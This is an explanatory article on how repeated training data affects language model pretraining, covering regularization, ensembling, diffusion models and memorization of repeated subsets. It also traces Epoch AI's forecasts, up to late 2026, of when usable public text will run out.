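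Chai and Xiong instead recommend increasing model size and epochs together until the loss stops improving near R_c. For 500 million unique tokens, their fit puts that point at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. However, their main experiment has no repeated runs below 5 training tokens per parameter, and the 2.2-billion-parameter model above had fewer than one. The two recommendations apply to different budgets. Below the point where loss stops improving, the exact split between model size and epochs hardly matters, because ignoring the harm from repetition when choosing it would raise the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte.

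### Training methods that make repetition more useful

Stronger regularization reduces the penalty. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay to ten times the standard strength, P fell by about 70%. The loss after a single epoch rose, so the change helps only with enough compute. With 250 million unique tokens, they estimated that it starts to help at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best settings with strong weight decay gave a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 at the standard strength.

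Kim and colleagues asked how far such methods could go if compute were unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens, and measured each improvement by how much more text the standard method would need to match it. The standard method already repeated the data, and its number of epochs and parameters were tuned. With tuned weight decay, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times as much text.

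They then tried ensembling, which means training several models on the same text with different random seeds and averaging their predictions. Ensembling five models of 1.4 billion parameters had the same effect as having 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models gave a factor of 5.17. This last figure is weaker evidence than the earlier ones, which come from models the team trained.

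These gains require a lot of compute. The 1.4-billion-parameter model is 140 times the Chinchilla-optimal size for 200 million tokens. Its best setting used eight epochs, so training it took about 1,100 times the compute of the Chinchilla-optimal run. Training the ensemble took at least five times as much compute as training that single model, and using it requires running every member.

Distilling an ensemble into a single model avoids the need to run every model in the ensemble. Researchers generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated text. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

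Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a smaller gain on top of strong weight decay. Their model predicts each next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden. Hiding tokens makes it harder for the model to recognize a particular passage and recall what follows. They tested models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens. By comparing fitted limits for infinitely large models, they estimated that the method was worth about 1.3 times as much unique text at 200 million to 400 million tokens. The method requires a second pass through the model for every batch.

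Diffusion language models hide tokens too, but learn to fill them in using the text on both sides. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* fitted the 2023 formula to 100 diffusion models and 100 standard ones, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters and 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. The repetition constant was about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for standard ones. On 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model trained for 500 epochs and reached a loss of 3.55, while the best standard model trained for 50 and reached 3.71.

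In a single epoch, diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute as standard models to reach the same loss. With repeated text, the compute they need to catch up grows roughly with the square of the amount of unique text. The fitted equation gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million unique tokens. An extreme extrapolation to a trillion tokens gives about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, nearly 80,000 times the compute of one Chinchilla-optimal epoch.

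The comparison also used standard weight decay for both kinds of model. Xu and colleagues reproduced diffusion's advantage at 257 million parameters, with a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the standard model. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the standard model. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so this does not prove the standard model is better. But most of the apparent gap between 500 and 31 is probably due to weak regularization of the standard models.

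Diffusion models also overfit eventually. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the models' loss falls and then rises with more epochs. As with standard models, the turning point comes later with more unique text and earlier with a larger model.

### Repeating only part of the data

Real training sets often repeat some data more than the rest, because filters miss some duplicates and developers deliberately reuse good sources such as Wikipedia. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues studied this uneven repetition in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), a year before the four-epoch result. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% appeared once and 10% were copies of a smaller subset. When 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, the loss of an 800-million-parameter model rose to about that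 of a model half its size. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a tiny one many thousands of times, raised the loss much less.

All of those models processed the same number of tokens, so the small ones were heavily overtrained. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment on models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, using training budgets proportional to model size. They again drew 10% of the tokens from a repeated subset, and the harm still peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. The peak came at about 1,400 passes over 50,000 tokens for the smallest model and about 155 passes over 4.5 million tokens for the largest.

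At the peak, the loss was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model did only as well as one trained on fresh text with 67% of the compute, and the smallest did only as well as one trained with 81%. These compute estimates depend on a curve fitted to just six runs, so they are less well established than the peak.

By comparison, the 2023 model with 8.7 billion parameters had a loss only 0.5% higher after four epochs, although just a quarter of its training tokens were unique. More than 90% of the tokens were unique in the runs of Chudnovsky and colleagues, so a shortage of unique tokens cannot explain the greater harm. If the repeated tokens had simply been useless, their models would have lost about 10% of their compute. They lost 19% to 33%, so the repeats must have interfered with learning from the other text.

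The likely reason is memorization. Hernandez and colleagues found that the damage peaked roughly when the loss on the repeated subset approached zero. Memorizing a tiny subset takes little of the model's capacity, and a large subset that appears only a few times is too hard to memorize. The model can memorize a subset between these extremes, but doing so takes up capacity it would otherwise use for general patterns. Four passes over a large corpus give the model much less opportunity to memorize it.

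Tests of copying support this explanation. With 3% repeated data at the worst number of repeats, the models predicted a repeated paragraph only about as well as models a third of their size, although their overall loss matched that of models only slightly smaller. The parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of a token and predict what followed it had also deteriorated. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so it is not specific to language models.

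Concentrating repetition in a smaller subset of the data matters less when that subset is repeated only a few times. Chai and Xiong compared two 45-million-parameter models trained with the same numbers of unique and repeated tokens. Drawing a third of the training tokens from a subset seen four times gave a loss only 0.004 bits per byte higher than drawing half from a subset seen twice. The timing of the repeats can matter far more. When they showed models each block of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, the loss rose by as much as 0.46.

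The most harmful number of repeats could be quite low for large models. In experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues, it fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. Their equation gives about six repeats when extended to 10 billion parameters, and a developer could easily reach that number by reusing a good source. But a model that size is about 30 times the size of their largest, and above roughly 60 billion parameters the equation gives less than one repeat, which is impossible.

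## Forecasts of when training text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the largest language models will use up the world's supply of usable public text in about 2028. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks and forecasts AI development, published the paper. The estimate assumes that developers will train on the same text several times. If they trained on it only once, the date would be about a year and a half earlier.

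### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

Epoch AI was much more pessimistic in its first forecast, in November 2022. It expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The first version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimated the total stock of language data at between 70 trillion and 70 quadrillion words. At the time, the largest training sets had about 2 trillion words and were growing by more than 50% a year, while the stock was growing by about 7%.

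Villalobos and colleagues had assumed that high-quality text, the scarce part of the supply, consisted of roughly equal amounts of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, about 10 trillion tokens in total. They raised this estimate fivefold after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections. Muennighoff and colleagues' results on repetition raised it by another factor of two to five. Together these changes give 100 to 250 trillion tokens, below the new central estimate of 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues reported.

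In April 2024, Stanford's annual AI Index still included Epoch AI's earlier projection, and news reports warned that text could run out that year. But Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported that Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, did not expect companies to feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

### The supply of text

The 2024 calculation starts with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues searched Google for 100 words whose frequency in web text they knew, and used the number of results to estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. When the team simulated the uncertainty in each value, they got a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range of 130 trillion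 to 2,100 trillion.

The page count is the weakest of these inputs. The team took Google's result counts from its API, which gives figures about twice as high as the ordinary search page. Using the search page's figures would roughly halve the estimated stock. As a check, the team estimated how much text internet users have written over the years and got 3,100 trillion tokens. That total is an upper bound because it includes private platforms.

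Much web text is too poor to be useful for training. Villalobos and colleagues were 95% confident that developers could train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly worse results. The low end comes from an experiment by Marion and colleagues, who got their best results by keeping about a tenth of a web crawl. Training on the rest seemed no better than repeating that tenth.

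The last step is to multiply the remaining text by a factor for repetition. Villalobos and colleagues read the 2023 experiments as showing that repetition could increase effective data by at most 3 to 15 times. They cut the upper figure to 5 because reaching 15 would take very many epochs, and developers typically use one to four.

The figures of 3 and 15 are close to two of the fitted values of R*_D, the repetition constant, which is 2.9 when only data loses value and 15.4 in the published formula. If they came from these values, they are slightly too low because R*_D leaves out the first pass, but the cut to 5 makes the difference unimportant. Under the published formula, a multiplier of 4 takes about 4.3 epochs and a multiplier of 5 takes about 5.6, so Epoch AI was assuming only slightly more repetition than the 2023 team had found to be nearly harmless.

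With 20% of the text kept and a multiplier of 4, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the effective stock is

510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 408 trillion tokens

This agrees with the paper's figure of around 400 trillion. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives the same estimate more loosely, as 300 trillion with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

### The demand for text and the 2028 date

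To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to the training set sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude (95% range 0.27 to 0.48). The largest sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens.

They also made a projection from the growth of compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes

C = 0.3 D²

This gives the number of tokens that a training run of any size would need. The two projections agree until around 2030, after which limits on power, chips and money slow the growth of compute. The team gave the two projections equal weight and assumed that the stock of text grows by up to 10% a year, which is too slow to make much difference.

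A simple calculation comes close to the published result. Growing training sets 41-fold, from 10 trillion tokens to 408 trillion, takes 4.2 years at 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. Starting from 2024, they would reach that size in 2028, the paper's median date. The equation above gives 5 × 10²⁸ operations for a run on 408 trillion tokens, which is also the paper's figure. The published 80% range for the date is 2026 to 2032.

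Repetition accounts for little of that range. The estimates of the indexed web differ by a factor of 16, which equals 3.2 years of growth. The estimates of the usable share differ by a factor of four, or 1.6 years. Using a repetition multiplier of 3 instead of 5 moves the date by only seven months.

### How much time repetition buys

The following figures, which are not in the paper, apply its central estimates to different values of repetition, starting from 102 trillion tokens of unique, filtered text. The delay is the base-10 logarithm of the multiplier, divided by 0.38.

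| Effective data / unique text | Effective stock (tokens) | Years of growth from 10T tokens | Delay compared with one pass | Compute-optimal run (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102T | 2.7 | none | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 306T | 3.9 | 1.3 years | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 4 | 408T | 4.2 | 1.6 years | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 5 | 510T | 4.5 | 1.8 years | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 16 | 1,632T | 5.8 | 3.2 years | 8 × 10²⁹ |

Repeating data seems to allow much larger training runs but to delay the shortage of text only briefly. The compute needed for a compute-optimal run grows with the square of the data, so four times as much text supports a run with 16 times as much compute. But developers have been increasing compute so quickly that they would reach a 16-fold increase in under two years.

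The bottom row is close to the maximum the published formula allows, and no developer could get all of that benefit. After 40 epochs, the effective data is 15.2 times the unique text, but the model has processed 40 times as many tokens. The run would therefore take about 2.6 times as much compute as one pass over the equivalent amount of fresh text.

Later evidence suggests a multiplier nearer 3 than 4. When the formula also accounts for excess parameters, four epochs on C4 are worth 3.1 times the unique text in the earlier worked example, instead of 3.7. Chai and Xiong's measurements imply a similar total of 2.5 to 3 times the unique text, if repeated tokens average half the value of fresh ones over four or five epochs. Lowering the multiplier from 4 to 3 brings forward the date when text runs out by four months and cuts the compute of the largest compute-optimal run by almost half, so an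 error in the repetition constant affects the date much less than the amount of compute the text can support.

The faster demand for text grows, the less repetition delays the shortage. Epoch AI separately estimates that language datasets are growing by a factor of 3.7 a year. At that rate, a multiplier of 4 from repetition would delay the shortage by just over a year.

### Overtraining and model design

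The 2028 date assumes compute-optimal training. Many developers instead overtrain, using a smaller model and more text, because the finished model then takes less compute to run. With five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, a run needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would bring the date forward to 2027, when the text would run out with a training run of about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. Overtraining by a factor of 100 would have exhausted the stock in 2025. They considered this much overtraining profitable under some assumptions about demand, but usually only smaller models come close to it. Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of almost 100 and the 70-billion-parameter version by a factor of 10.

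Repetition could offset part of this, since repeated tokens keep their value for longer in overtrained models. At 100 tokens per parameter, the half-value point in Chai and Xiong's fit is about eight epochs, when the reused text is worth roughly 4.5 times the unique text. That would recover about half of the year lost to overtraining. However, their models were far smaller than frontier models.

Mixture-of-experts models could also bring the limit closer, because they use only some of their parameters for each token and so need less compute per token. Epoch AI noted in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that such models might exhaust the text at a tenth of the compute or less, but left them out of its estimates because their scaling laws were poorly understood.

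Progress would continue for a while after new text runs out, since developers could keep training larger models on the same text. Using the Chinchilla law with 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that larger models could provide the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off. The actual benefit depends on how quickly excess parameters lose value, and the fitted formulas give different rates.

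### Other estimates that count repeated text

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* compares text with three other possible limits on training: power, chips and the time needed to pass data through very large models. It calculates that the roughly 500 trillion tokens of the indexed web would support a run of 8 × 10²⁸ operations. This estimate includes repetition, although the main text appears to leave it out. Epoch AI explains in a note that it divided the stock by five for quality and multiplied it by five for repeated epochs, so the two adjustments cancel out. Without repetition, the limit would be 25 times lower, at about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

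Even with repetition, text alone would not support the training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Its conclusion that power would become a constraint before data therefore depends on images and video, which it expected to roughly triple the available data. With these included, it estimated that data would support training runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² operations. An example of how to reach the top of that range uses ten epochs and counts repeated data as worth as much as new data. Under the 2023 formula, ten epochs are worth 7.8 times the unique data instead of ten times, which is a small correction to a range this wide.

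Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, assumed much more repetition. In *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, he repeated 100 trillion tokens, almost the same as Epoch AI's filtered stock, 20 times to get 2 quadrillion. He guessed that a model trained this way should have about 150 tokens per parameter, which implies 13 trillion active parameters and a training run of 1.6 × 10²⁹ operations. He estimated that the run would take around 30 gigawatts of power and cost $800 billion with the chips then about to become available.

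Counting every repeat in full gives the right compute for such a run but overstates what the run would achieve. Under the 2023 formula, 20 epochs are worth 11.9 times the unique text, so the 2 quadrillion tokens processed are worth about 1.2 quadrillion fresh ones. Training the same model on that much fresh text would take about 9 × 10²⁸ operations. If only the value of repeated data decays, the multiplier is 3.9 and the equivalent run would take 3 × 10²⁸ operations.

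Nesov's result is only about three times Epoch AI's 5 × 10²⁸, even though he assumed five times as much repetition, because he also assumed a much higher ratio of tokens to parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on 2 quadrillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations. He chose a higher ratio because it might rise with compute. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 implied about 41 tokens per parameter at the scale of its largest model, while experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek implied only about 12 at a similar scale. He put the plausible range for very large runs at 20 to 200. This uncertainty also affects Epoch AI's estimate, since the 408 trillion tokens would support a run only half as large at 40 tokens per parameter.

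### The forecasts in late 2026

Epoch AI has kept the broad outline of its 2024 forecast. Its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that there are 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens of public human text and that training sets grow by a factor of 2.7 a year. It concluded that training runs could use all of this text before 2030, especially if models are overtrained. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still cited the 2026 to 2032 range. In late November 2026, the recent studies on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page covered chips, data centers and compute spending, and none gave a new estimate of the text stock.

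Disclosed training sets and training compute are consistent with the forecast so far. Meta reported 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024. In 2025, it reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3, although neither total consists entirely of human-written text. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A compute-optimal run of that size would need 41 trillion tokens. Grok 4's run used a hundredth of the compute at which Epoch AI expects text to run out. With frontier compute growing about fivefold a year, developers would reach that level in 2.9 years, or around 2028.

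This comparison treats all of Grok 4's compute as training on text. Reasoning training, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers, uses far less human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of generated tokens when it trained R1. If more compute goes to this kind of training, demand for human text will grow more slowly than compute.

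Nobody outside the leading companies can check how much text they now repeat, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training sets for several of their most compute-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI. If the largest sets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year from 40 trillion tokens in April 2025, they would have reached about 170 trillion by December 2026. That is more than the central estimate of 102 trillion tokens of unique, filtered text, so developers on that trend would already need to repeat text, loosen their filters or use other data. Some leading researchers say that the supply of high-quality human text is exhausted. That would be compatible with a forecast that text runs out in 2028, because the forecast includes the value of training on the same text more than once.

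Epoch AI does not expect training to stop growing when new human text runs out. In *AI in 2030*, it estimated that images, video and audio could increase the public data stock tenfold or more, enough for 2.6 years of growth at the 2024 rate. That is more than a repetition multiplier of 4 provides, but only if training on such data improves models as much as training on text does. Private messages and social media posts could add another year and a half, although Villalobos and colleagues thought that privacy law and divided ownership would make most of this text unavailable for training.

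Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could remove the limit. It works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. By early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing around 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Epoch AI estimated that generating a good enough training set would take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. Repeating text avoids this extra compute, so it should remain the option that takes less compute for the first few epochs.

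The evidence for synthetic data is weaker in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Stanford HAI reported that mixing synthetic data with real data can speed up training by five to ten times at scale, but does not produce a better final model than real data alone. Training on synthetic data alone had worked for small models and narrow tasks, but those gains had not carried over to large general-purpose models.
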